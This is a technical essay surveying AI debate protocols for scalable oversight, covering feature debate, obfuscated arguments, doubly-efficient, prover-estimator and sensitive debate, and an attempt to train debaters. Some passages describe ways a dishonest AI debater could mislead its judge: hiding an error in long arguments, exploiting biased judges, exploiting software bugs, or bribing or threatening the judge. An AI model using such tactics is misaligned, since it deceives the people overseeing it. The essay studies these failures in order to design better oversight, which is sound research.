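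$$L\,\frac{n+2}{2^{\,n+1}}$$

whatever the opponent does. With $L=1$, that is 0.31 after six arguments a side, 0.11 after 15 and less than 0.01 after 55. (The paper restates the bound as $L/2^{\lfloor\sqrt N\rfloor}$, which is too optimistic for some short debates.)

This guarantee holds even if the question depends on infinitely many features, but someone has to know in advance that the later features matter little. The bridge example doesn't meet this condition because the tenth cable matters as much as the first.

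### Swapping who speaks last

In practice nobody knows the true answer, so Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the speaking order to detect when optimal answers could be far from it. If both debaters give optimal answers, whoever speaks last wins by the distance between the two answers. A large swing when the order changes therefore means the interval of optimal answers is wide. Since the truth can't be close to both ends, at least one optimal answer must be wrong by half the width or more. In the example with two weighted coins, the interval is 72 percentage points wide, so at least one optimal answer is off by 36 points or more.

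A small swing is much less informative. In the bridge debate, the judge ends at 1/256 whoever speaks last, and in the car debate with two arguments a side, the judge always ends at 12%. Both debates pass the test even though the judge's final answers are badly wrong. The test is also uninformative if the debaters agree, because neither can then win. People may also give extra weight to whatever they hear first, which could hide the last speaker's advantage.

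### What the debaters leave out

The judge in feature debate could do better by considering what the debaters don't mention. If Bob had the chance to point out a broken cable but talked about paint instead, the cables are probably sound.

Economists studied this long before AI debate. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between informed parties is not generally enough to reveal the truth if the decision maker is unsophisticated, although strongly opposed interests can reduce the need for sophistication. In feature debate, the debaters' interests are completely opposed, but the limit on arguments can still keep the judge from learning the truth.

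Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, worked out the best rule for a listener who has time to hear only two facts. Five facts each favour one of two debaters, and the listener wants to side with whoever has at least three. Debaters can cite only facts in their own favour. If each cites one, a listener who counts them will almost always see a tie.

The best rule makes the second debater's reply depend on the first debater's choice:

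| The first debater cites | The second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

This gives the wrong result in only three of the 32 possible cases, and no rule does better under these restrictions. It works because a second debater who fails to give a required reply has in effect admitted that the facts allowed as replies favour the opponent. The rule can still look unfair, because all five facts are equally important, yet facts 1 and 3 do not count as answers to each other.

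People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine arguing that education had improved in most capital cities, against an opponent who had just pointed out that it had declined in Amsterdam. The students could reply with one of four other cities where education had improved, and 78% thought Brussels would be the best reply.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) takes the idea much further. A politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. One economist has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which economist has more and has time to hear only four from each.

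Four genuine examples on each side don't show which economist has more. But if the politician announces in advance a preference for countries with seven letters in their names, the economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that qualify, even though the length of a name has nothing to do with wages. A more systematic rule ranks all possible sets of four examples at random and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked set. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 but only 70 from 8, so this rule picks the wrong economist about once in 500 debates. If the economists know each other's examples, a more elaborate rule picks the right one more than 99.99% of the time.

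These rules are hard to use. The elaborate one must cover about 65 million possible submissions from each economist, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete in general. The politician must also stick to a rule that looks absurd. The rule only identifies the side with more examples, and that side may be wrong.

### Claims that the opponent can challenge

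Feature debate also leaves out broad claims, which Kovařík and Carey consider its most important omission. In the bridge debate, Alice can't claim that all ten cables are sound and challenge Bob to name a broken one. If she could, one claim and one failed challenge would settle the question. Glazer and Rubinstein mention the same remedy for their five facts. The first debater names three that he says are favourable, and the second wins only by showing that one of them isn't, so the listener checks at most one fact and never makes a mistake.

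The cross-examination method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also makes parity questions manageable. After each coin, Alice writes down whether the number of heads so far is odd or even, and Bob points to a wrong step if there is one.

The bridge and coin examples show what goes wrong when debaters can only list facts, but they are weak evidence against debates with richer arguments. The same difficulty may arise in other forms, since some true answers will take more explaining than a given judge can follow. To study this, Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling claims as a network in which the probability of each claim depends on others. They doubt such networks would be practical for real debates, because they are hard to build and require a lot of computation.

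### Lies and biased judges

Kovařík and Carey exclude lies because the judge can check any one feature. If Bob lies about a cable, Alice points it out, the judge inspects the cable, and Bob receives a penalty. The threat of this deters him, so the judge rarely has to check anything. But the threat only works for statements that the judge can check and the opponent knows to be false.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) analyses a zero-sum debate in which nothing limits the debaters' ability to make a case for either answer. In the worst equilibrium, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium, their arguments carry no information, and the judge can do no better than to ignore them.

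The judge in feature debate also starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each world is. A biased judge might start the car debate at 5% instead of 50%, which subtracts about 3 from the log-odds. This judge would end at 28% instead of 88% after hearing all the evidence, so a longer debate wouldn't help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable oversight.

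*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a proposal to let Bob overrule the judge on a small fraction of questions, so that Alice wins only if her argument survives a few wrong judgments. One weakness the post identifies is that a judge who is rarely wrong about ordinary questions may often be wrong about the strange ones that trained debaters learn to raise.

Debaters might also win without arguing about the question. Kovařík and Carey mention exploiting a bug in the software that runs the debate, or bribing or threatening the judge. A threat can work as long as the judge believes it, even if the debater could never carry it out.

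Kovařík and Carey's results assume that both debaters know everything about the world and argue perfectly. Real debaters may differ in skill, and one who is losing may complicate the argument, hoping the opponent will make a mistake, as losing Go players do. Kovařík and Carey suggest studying this by giving two copies of the same debater different amounts of computing power.

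## Long arguments with a hidden error: debaters with limited computing power

Limited computing power can help the dishonest side of a debate even when both debaters have the same amount of it. Alice, the dishonest debater, can give an argument so long that neither she nor Bob can find the error they both know it contains. Researchers have proposed two remedies. In one, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check, which works only if the argument is short enough to write out. In the other, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, but this method can reject true claims. In 2026, small language models learned very little when researchers tried to train them with the second method.

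### Debates about physics

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions. The judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they needed the debaters' help. The researchers changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from being vague or evasive. For example, if a statement was ambiguous, the opponent could question the speaker's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that point.

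One tactic still worked after every change. The dishonest debater argues for a false answer in many plausible steps. A few of the steps must be wrong, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

An argument with a hidden error can be constructed in formal logic. Suppose Alice has to defend a claim $F$ that both debaters know is false. She picks a statement $A$ that, as far as either debater knows, is equally likely to be true or false, and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, the first one is. So exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can only guess which.

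Alice can split each claim again. To defend $A$, she picks another uncertain statement $B$ and claims "if $B$, then $A$" and "if the previous claim is true, then so is $A$". Both are true if $A$ is true, and exactly one is false if $A$ is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, she has about a million claims, one of them false. Bob would have to guess right 20 times in a row to reach it.

If the judge rejected every long argument that Bob says contains an error, a dishonest Bob could defeat honest arguments by saying the same about them. Nearly every step the judge checks will be correct whether or not the argument contains an error. Honest arguments can also be just as long as flawed ones. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments, each already had about 30 claims. To side with the honest debater, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99%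 sure of a single claim.

The evidence comes from a small number of debates, and the researchers hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. But they constructed such arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, which suggests that the tactic works widely.

### Knowing that a number isn't prime

Someone can be certain that an error exists without being able to find it. Tests for prime numbers routinely give this kind of knowledge. If an odd number $p$ is prime, then $2^{p-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $p$. Dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

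The Miller-Rabin test, a more reliable version of this check, works quickly even on numbers with hundreds of digits. Factoring such numbers can be far harder, and RSA encryption depends on that difficulty.

Suppose Alice claims that a 617-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains a factor. Bob has run the Miller-Rabin test, so he knows she is wrong about at least one range. But if he could reliably tell which one in each round, he could factor the number.

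A hidden error breaks the step in the PSPACE proof where Bob picks the half of the computation he thinks is wrong. The theorem is still correct because it assumes Bob has unlimited computing power and can work through both halves himself. With limited computing power, he has to guess which half is wrong, while lying takes Alice almost no computation.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust only claims that the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity theory, limiting debaters to polynomial time shrinks the set of problems we can hope to solve by debate from PSPACE to a class called MA. MA resembles NP, except that the algorithm checking the proof may use randomness and has a small chance of error.

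They don't think the example with primes would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is known to be hard, so his failure to find a factor means little. The physics arguments gave the judge no similar reason to discount a failure to find the error. An expert's confidence may rest on experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, so any argument the layperson could follow may be very different from the expert's own reasoning, and the expert might be unable to find an error in it. Language models that learn from enormous amounts of text may often be in the same position.

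### Human judgment as a black box

Many debates end in a question that only a person can answer, unlike a precise question such as whether a number has a factor. Theorists model the person as a *human-judgment oracle*, a black box that takes one small question and returns yes or no.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan to find the relevant studies, exclude any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Carrying out the plan may require asking the oracle thousands of questions like "Does this study have a clear flaw?"

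The debaters can also consult the oracle, in the sense that they can use what they learned in training to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's questions to the oracle take up a person's time.

Treating human judgment as a black box rules out some of the most powerful methods for checking a computation. According to a 1992 theorem, a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any question in PSPACE. The proof requires a full description of the computation, and the theorem can fail when part of the computation is a black box. Two competing debaters can still help the judge in that case.

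### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 paper's basic protocol, doubly-efficient debate, has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the plan and writes down every step, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, putting at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it isn't.

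This is the same cross-examination of a circuit as before, except that some of the gates are human answers. Bob can find a wrong step by carrying out the plan himself, so even if the plan calls for ten thousand human judgments, an actual person has to make only one.

The protocol defines a constant-sum game in which Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her answer, and Bob's is the probability that the judge rejects it. The honest side can always win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so honesty is a dominant strategy. The protocol is called "doubly-efficient" because both the honest debaters and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

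People often disagree, so a second version lets the oracle answer at random. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and a random number decides which answer the plan continues with. To generate this number, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and keep the fractional part, which is random as long as one debater chose at random. Alice doesn't control the result, so she can't claim that 1,000 coin flips all came up heads. If Bob challenges a probability, the judge asks many people the question and compares the share who say yes with the probability Alice stated.

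The number of people doesn't depend on how long the plan is, but it can still be enormous. Suppose that changing every human probability by at most one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by less than $K$ points. The protocol then asks for about

$$192\,(150K)^2 \ln 100$$

judgments, which is roughly 20 million when $K=1$. In return, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, and a version that the researchers checked with the proof software Lean uses different ones. But nobody could use this version in practice without a much smaller constant.

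### The price of writing everything out

Both versions require honest debaters to carry out the whole computation. If Alice has written a large program, she has to explain every piece thoroughly enough to answer in advance any criticism Bob could make.

A more serious problem is that an AI system may use shortcuts people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers what happens when each of the system's steps expands into many that a person could check. If the system needs a million steps and each expands into a million, the full argument has a trillion steps.

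Alice could avoid this by writing down only her own million steps and expanding the one that Bob disputes, for a total of two million. But this would make obfuscated arguments possible again. She could include a million subquestions that neither debater can answer and get one of them wrong, and Bob could only guess which one.

The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer such questions. In the example with primes, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. Because he knows the answer, he can catch her if she bluffs. But for some problems it is hard to make up a test question with a known answer, and Alice might also say that she doesn't know.

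### Asking Bob for probabilities

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposed a different solution. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to say which one is wrong. Alice then picks the subclaim to examine next.

A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
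2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. Once a subclaim is simple enough, Alice says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high, and the judge decides whether it is true.

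Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current payoffs. If the debaters split claims $d$ times, Alice's average payoff is

$$\frac{b}{\rho^{\,d+1}} \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{a_k\,(m_k-p_k)}{\rho^{\,k}} \;+\; a_0\,(v-p_0),$$

and Bob's is the same amount with the opposite sign. The rounds count down from $d$ to 0. In each round, $p_k$ is Bob's probability for the current claim, and $a_k$ is 1 if Alice calls it too low, −1 if she calls it too high and 0 if she calls it about right.

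The first term rewards Alice according to $b$, the probability Bob originally gave to her answer. The middle terms check whether Bob is consistent. His probabilities for the subclaims of the current claim imply a probability for that claim, which is $m_k$. In the last term, $v$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for true and 0 for false. Because $\rho$ is greater than 1, the stakes rise each round.

Suppose a shipment of vaccine counts as overheated if at least two of its three thermometers went above 8 °C. All three did, and Alice correctly says the shipment overheated. Let $\rho=2$ and $d=1$, so Alice splits the claim once, into one subclaim per thermometer, and the judge reads the thermometer she picks.

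| Bob's probabilities | Opening reward | Consistency check | Judge's check | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% throughout | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% that it overheated, then 100% for each thermometer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% that it overheated, then 47% for each thermometer | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Bob loses the least by telling the truth. If he lies at the start and then corrects himself, the consistency check lowers his payoff. If he keeps lying, he has to be off by at least 53 percentage points on some thermometer, and the judge's check lowers his payoff even more. Alice also does best by telling the truth. If she had said that the shipment was fine, an honest Bob would have held her payoff to 0.

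### Why Bob doesn't have to find the error

Now suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says the main claim is certainly false, exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. So he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true.

Whichever subclaim Alice picks, she can't gain on average. If she says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. If she says it is too high, the gains and losses are reversed. Bob's probabilities also fit his opening statement, so she gains nothing from the consistency check either, even though Bob hasn't found the error.

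This works only if Bob knows as much as Alice. If she inserted the error herself, she could pick the false subclaim, say that 99% is too high, and collect 0.99 for exposing it. When a reader raised this possibility, Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or context. Even then, a trained Bob might miss something that Alice knows.

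### When honest arguments lose

Suppose instead that the main claim and all 100 subclaims are true. Bob can give the same probabilities as before. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only one percentage point off on each subclaim, so Alice earns 0.01.

To avoid this, an honest Alice needs a *stable* argument. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

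In the three-thermometer example, the conclusion can be wrong only if at least two readings are wrong. If each reading is wrong 10% of the time, two or more can be wrong at most 15% of the time, so the argument is 1.5-stable. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct is only 100-stable. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps are wrong at the same time, the argument always contains an error.

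Brown-Cohen and Irving say that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. Mathematical proofs usually don't rest on independent evidence, since one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

Their first preprint had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the truth of the others. The corrected version uses each subclaim's overall probability.

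Barnes praised the mathematics but objected that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post. The post's original question was how to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and this protocol rejects both if they are unstable. She hoped for a protocol that accepts an unstable argument when the debaters would have known where to look for an error. Her objection seems right, but avoiding false conclusions is still useful if people can tolerate missing some true ones.

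### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. First, suppose Alice can answer every subclaim that comes up and has a $\rho$-stable argument. By being honest, she can then earn an average of at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$, whatever Bob does. Second, for any strategy of Alice's, there is a reply by Bob that holds her average payoff, over all the questions in training, to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta,$$

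where $\eta$ can be as small as we like if Bob has enough computing power. This part doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable. Wrong answers therefore cost her something. In the example with $\rho=2$ and $d=1$, being wrong on a tenth of the questions costs her about 0.025 per debate.

The result is about *Stackelberg equilibria*, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best when the other player sees it and gives the best reply. Alice is the leader here. If she can nearly always answer every subclaim and give a stable argument, then in every such equilibrium she answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number fixed in advance.

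This guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate in two ways. It holds only on average over questions, so Alice could be wrong every time about some rare kind of question. Bob's reply may also depend on Alice's strategy, so a Bob who does well against the current Alice may fail after she changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training Bob several times for each update to Alice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a later protocol that removes both weaknesses.

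The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't provide a practical way to find him. It starts with a Bob who considers all combinations of true and false subclaims equally likely. Whenever a test based on Alice's abilities can distinguish his probabilities from the truth, the proof adjusts them so that the test no longer can. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed, so the final Bob isn't too complicated. But each adjustment requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure on the hard questions that debate is meant for.

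"Not too complicated" can still mean a lot of computation. With three subclaims per split, $\rho=2$, ten splits and a guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time, the bound lets Bob consult Alice's strategy about $6\times10^{15}$ times for every bit in the question, leaving aside a constant factor. The full argument has only $3^{10}=59{,}049$ final subclaims to check. Adding splits doesn't help, because each one multiplies Bob's work in this bound by $\rho^2=4$ but the number of final subclaims by only three. The bound shows a saving only for arguments that are more stable and very long. A trained Bob might need far less computation than the proof allows, but only experiments can show whether he does.

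The theorem also assumes the judge's answers are correct. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that if people are biased in a predictable way, Alice can choose subclaims on which their answers contradict each other. Bob then loses either by being inconsistent or by disagreeing with the judge. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big problem.

### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play Alice and Bob. The questions came from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test with passages often several thousand words long. Each debate started from a claim that a certain answer was correct. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked each final subclaim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

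Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. Guan and Hou trained them for up to 100 rounds, with three debates per question in each round. They updated Bob every round and Alice every fifth round, so Alice received at most 20 updates. They trained Alice by reinforcement learning, rewarding her for finding subclaims where Bob's probability was wrong and for reaching correct answers.

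Bob was trained to minimize his Brier score, $(y-p)^2$, where $p$ is his probability and $y$ is 1 if the judge considers the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. A Bob who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score fluctuated throughout training. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds.

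One debate from the 3-billion-parameter model shows part of the problem. Alice's subclaims were barely related to the claims they were supposed to support. Bob gave probabilities close to 50% at every stage, even though his prompt included the passage.

Guan and Hou blame the failures on a basic mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, not merely on small models. The experiment is too limited to show this. Alice barely changed during training, so it provides little evidence of how she would behave if she learned to respond to her rewards. Guan and Hou also list small models, short debates and unreliable verdicts among the likely causes, and they say their results don't refute the theory.

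The experiment also doesn't test the theorem, which describes debaters who have already reached an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that arguments are stable and that Alice can answer her own subclaims, and neither was true of these models. In the protocol, Bob's payoff is the exact opposite of Alice's, but Guan and Hou trained him to match the judge's verdicts. That should have made his task easier, so his failure is some evidence that small models have trouble assigning probabilities to claims about long texts.

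The debates also contained no deliberately obfuscated arguments, so the experiment couldn't show whether the protocol defeats them. Guan and Hou propose to train Bob on subclaims that a program can check reliably until his probabilities are accurate, then train both debaters together, and finally test them on long arguments with hidden errors. In 2025, Irving said that debate experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak to detect the problem, and that he hoped to build datasets designed to reveal it.

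## Claims that rest on many studies: a debate that rejects fragile arguments

Bob can catch a false argument without knowing where its errors are, as long as the argument needs many errors to reach its conclusion. Suppose Alice says that most studies support a claim when most of them don't. She must have misdescribed a good share of them, so a few random checks will probably find one. Li and colleagues build a debate protocol around such checks in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026). The protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate, and they prove that it is close to the best possible if human judgment is a black box. However, Alice loses whenever her conclusion depends on too few pieces of evidence, even if the conclusion is true.

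### One round of the debate

In the paper's main example, Alice is an AI system that has carried out a research project in quantitative social science. She claims that a certain statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees beforehand to accept this if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. A round then has four steps:

1. Alice splits the claim into parts, one per paper, and says for each part whether that paper is correct and supports the claim. Under the agreed rule, her answers must lead to the conclusion she is defending.
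2. Bob calculates how fragile her conclusion is. If the result is above a limit fixed in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one part at random, using probabilities that he works out from the structure of the argument.
4. That part becomes the new claim, and Alice splits it in the next round.

After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the one part that remains. Alice wins if the person agrees with her answer to it.

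### Measuring fragility

Li and colleagues measure fragility with *fractional block sensitivity*, a number from the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. Let $z$ be Alice's list of yes-or-no answers and $f$ the agreed rule that turns the answers into a conclusion. A *sensitive block* is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. Give each sensitive block $B$ a weight $w_B \ge 0$, so that the blocks containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. The sensitivity is the largest total weight this allows:

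$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\max \sum_B w_B \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \ \text{ for every answer } i .$$

A high value means that a few errors could overturn the conclusion in many different ways.

The vaccine shipment counts as overheated if at least two of its three thermometers went above 8 °C. If Alice says that all three did, reversing any two answers changes the conclusion. Each thermometer belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so each pair can have weight ½, for a total of 1.5. The same argument was 1.5-stable in prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues show that the two measures are equivalent.

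This maximisation is a linear program, and it has a *dual*, a minimisation with the same optimal value:

$$\mathrm{fbs}_z(f)=\min \sum_i t_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad t_i\ge 0 \ \text{ and } \ \sum_{i\in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B .$$

Bob can use the dual to choose which answer to check. It assigns each answer a weight $t_i$ so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would change the conclusion. So if Bob draws answers in proportion to their weights, he picks a wrong one with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. With the thermometers, each weight is ½, so Bob picks each one a third of the time. A false conclusion requires at least two wrong readings, so he picks a wrong one at least two thirds of the time.

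The weights can also be unequal. Suppose a drug counts as effective if one large trial and at least two of three small trials found a benefit, and Alice says all four did. One error about the large trial would overturn her conclusion, but it would take two errors about the small ones. The dual gives the large trial weight 1 and each small trial ½, so Bob picks the large trial 40% of the time and each small one 20%. If Alice's conclusion is false, he then catches an error at least 40% of the time. If he picked all four equally often, he would catch an error about the large trial alone only 25% of the time.

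### Ninety-nine papers

With 99 papers, a majority is 50. If Alice says that 66 papers support the claim, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong for the claim to fail. Giving each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 satisfies the dual, and the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 3.9. If the claim is false and Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a wrong answer is at least 17/66, or about 26%.

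Suppose Alice cites 50 papers in support of the claim, and an error in any one of them would overturn it. Each paper is then a sensitive block on its own, so the sensitivity is 50 and Bob's chance may be as low as 2%. To show that the conclusion is too fragile, he only has to point out that removing any one paper would reverse it.

If the limit is 4, 66 is the smallest count that Bob will accept. It is also a liar's best choice. If she said that all 99 papers support the claim, at least 50 of her answers would be wrong, and Bob would catch her more than half the time.

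Checking papers at random takes far less work than making certain of the conclusion. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) explains that a set of answers proves a conclusion only if it overlaps every sensitive block, meaning every group of answers that would overturn the conclusion if they all changed. Here that means verifying 50 of the 66 papers, since verifying only 49 would leave 17 unchecked, and 17 errors could overturn the conclusion.

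The calculation is easy because every paper counts equally. An arbitrary rule for combining 99 answers could have up to $2^{99}$ sensitive blocks, far too many to list. Li and colleagues assume that the rule is simple and that everyone agrees on it.

### Three levels

A person may not be able to judge whether a paper is correct, so Alice may have to split that question too. As an artificial example, suppose each paper rests on 99 analyses and each analysis on 99 details that a person can check. The full tree then has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ leaves, one for each detail.

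If the sensitivity is 66/17 at every level and Alice's original claim is false, Bob follows the lie to the last level with probability at least $(17/66)^3$, or about 1 in 58. Alice can't know which path he will draw, and they can repeat the debate. After 268 runs, the probability that Bob has caught a lie is at least 99%, and people have judged 268 details.

The table shows what happens at other margins, assuming that Alice claims the same number of supporting parts at all three levels.

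| Supporting parts out of 99 | Errors needed | Sensitivity | Runs to catch a lie with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 34 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 77 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 268 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 746 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | about 576,000 |

In the last row, random checks take more work than verifying all $50^3=125{,}000$ details that Alice relies on, which would give certainty. A higher limit on fragility lets Alice use more delicate arguments, but people have to run more debates to check them.

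Alice also has to do more work than the judges. She answers 297 questions per run, or up to about 80,000 in 268 runs, though she never has to write out the full tree. During training, a single run per question would give a weak signal, because a liar could go undetected in 57 runs out of 58.

### Why honesty pays on every question

Suppose Alice's answer is true, she has an argument below the fragility limit at every level, and she can answer each part correctly. If she uses that argument and answers correctly, her answers fit her conclusion, Bob can't call the argument too fragile, and the person at the end agrees with her. She wins every run whatever Bob does, so honesty is a dominant strategy for her.

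If Alice's answer is false, at least one of her answers in the first round is wrong, and Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of drawing a wrong one, where $\rho$ is the limit. The same applies in each later round, so after $d$ rounds he has caught her with probability at least $1/\rho^{\,d}$. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, this holds for every question, and Bob can use the same method whatever Alice does.

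Li and colleagues call honesty dominant for Bob as well, which is nearly right if there are enough runs. In a single run, a Bob who knew where the error was would do better to pick it than to draw at random. But after enough runs, random draws win almost every time, so he would gain little by picking the error himself.

They also expect dominant strategies to be easier to train than Stackelberg equilibria, but the paper has no experiments. It isn't clear that Bob needs training at all. He solves a linear program and makes a random draw, which an ordinary program could do, and he never judges whether an answer is true. So the protocol avoids the problem that led to KataGo's defeat, an opponent with the same blind spot, but adversarial play also has very little role in it.

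*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single untrusted AI system can prove its answer without an opponent, to a verifier who asks people few questions, if the answer would stay the same after a small fraction of the human judgments changed. Li and colleagues point out that this condition amounts to giving every human judgment the same weight. Chen and colleagues' method also requires a full description of the computation at the start, whereas in the debate Alice can decide how to split each claim when she reaches it.

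### When the judge makes mistakes

The guarantees assume that the person who gives the final verdict is always right. If Alice has to win all 268 runs, a single wrong verdict can decide the result, even though the protocol rejects conclusions that depend on a single piece of evidence. If people get 1% of the details wrong at random, an honest Alice would win all the runs only 7% of the time.

Having three people judge each detail and letting the majority decide raises an honest Alice's survival rate to 92%, but requires 804 judgments. Chen and colleagues recommend the same kind of redundancy, either by asking more people or by rephrasing the question.

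Redundancy doesn't help if most people share a misconception, because a dishonest Alice could build her argument on it.

Wrong verdicts may do more damage during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from verdicts. In some cases it constructs, the best learner makes at most $D$ mistakes if every verdict is right, but $k$ wrong verdicts force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $D\times k$. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels need not add many more than $k$ mistakes in the long run. These are worst cases, so they don't show how much harm a few wrong verdicts would usually do.

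### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. They treat an honest Bob and the judge as one checker, who sees Alice's whole tree and can talk to her freely. The checker can learn whether a leaf is true only by querying human judgment.

Suppose the checker makes $m$ queries and every split in the tree has sensitivity at least $\rho$. There are then so many ways to overturn the conclusion that, for at least one sensitive block, the probability that the queries touch it is at most $m/\rho^{\,d}$. Imagine a second world where human judgment differs only on that block. The original claim is true in one world and false in the other, but a checker whose queries miss the block gets the same answers in both.

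With a sensitivity of 66/17 at all three levels, a checker who wants to be right 99% of the time in either world needs at least 58 queries. The protocol uses 268, so a constant-factor improvement may be possible, but the number of queries must still grow at least as fast as $\rho^{\,d}$ because sensitivities multiply from one level to the next. Li and colleagues note that *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) leads to the same bound.

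The lower bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one human judgment, but its debaters have to work through all 970,299 leaves. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that it can be enough for the judge to read a few dozen bits. Neither figure includes the debaters' work, so neither result contradicts the lower bound.

The bound also assumes that the question at each leaf is different. If all 99 papers used the same dataset and their correctness depended only on whether that dataset was sound, one query would be enough to check them all.

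### Proofs and other chains

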